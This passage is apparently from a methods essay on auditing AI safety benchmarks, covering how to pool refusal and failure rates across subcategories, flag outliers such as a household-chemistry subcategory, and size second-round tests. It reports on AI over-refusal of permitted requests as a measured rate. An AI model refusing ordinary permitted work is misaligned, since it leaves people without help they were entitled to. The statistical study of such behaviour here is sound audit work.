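The simplest reply to the objection is to publish the raw count, the raw interval and the pooled estimate side by side. This takes the auditor no extra work, and readers who see six refusals in ten next to a pooled rate of 23% will notice the discrepancy.

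The auditor should also check whether the pooled model fits each subcategory, as the last column of the table does. Household chemistry's result would occur in only one of 2,300 ordinary subcategories, which suggests that it doesn't belong with its sibling subcategories. The auditor should therefore stop pooling it with them or use a model that allows for outliers. Luettgau and colleagues recommend comparing statistical models by a score for how well they would predict new data. That is sensible for choosing an overall design, but the score adds up all the results, so ten badly predicted prompts will barely affect it when the other subcategories supply thousands.

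Such a check can catch only large differences. If a subcategory's true over-refusal rate is 30%, the most likely result is three refusals in ten prompts. Ordinary subcategories produce that result too often for it to prove anything, so the auditor needs more prompts. A reasonable plan is to test ten prompts in every subcategory and continue wherever the model refuses three or more. This would catch a subcategory with a true rate of 60% about 99% of the time, but would miss one with a rate of 30% in 38% of cases.

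Even so, the plan requires far fewer prompts. Estimating one subcategory's rate to within ten percentage points can take nearly 100 prompts, so covering all 2,940 subcategories of *HaloGuard 1.0* could take more than 280,000. A first round of ten prompts each takes 29,400. If all the subcategories were ordinary, about 100 would need a second round by chance alone.

Subcategories of severe harm should get a second round of testing even if the first result isn't surprising. Suppose a model answers none of ten harmful requests in a subcategory, and the sibling subcategories have an average failure rate of 5%. Pooling with the same strength as before lowers the upper end of the interval from 28% to 12%. Most of that reassurance comes from the siblings, and it would be false for a subcategory like the entertainment requests, which lack the usual warning signs. Showing from the subcategory's own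 results that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 380 prompts with no failures. A developer who can't write that many realistic prompts should report the wider interval.

When an auditor runs a second round, the new estimate should use only the prompts from that round. The auditor chose the subcategory because its first ten results looked bad, so including them would make the rate look higher than it is.
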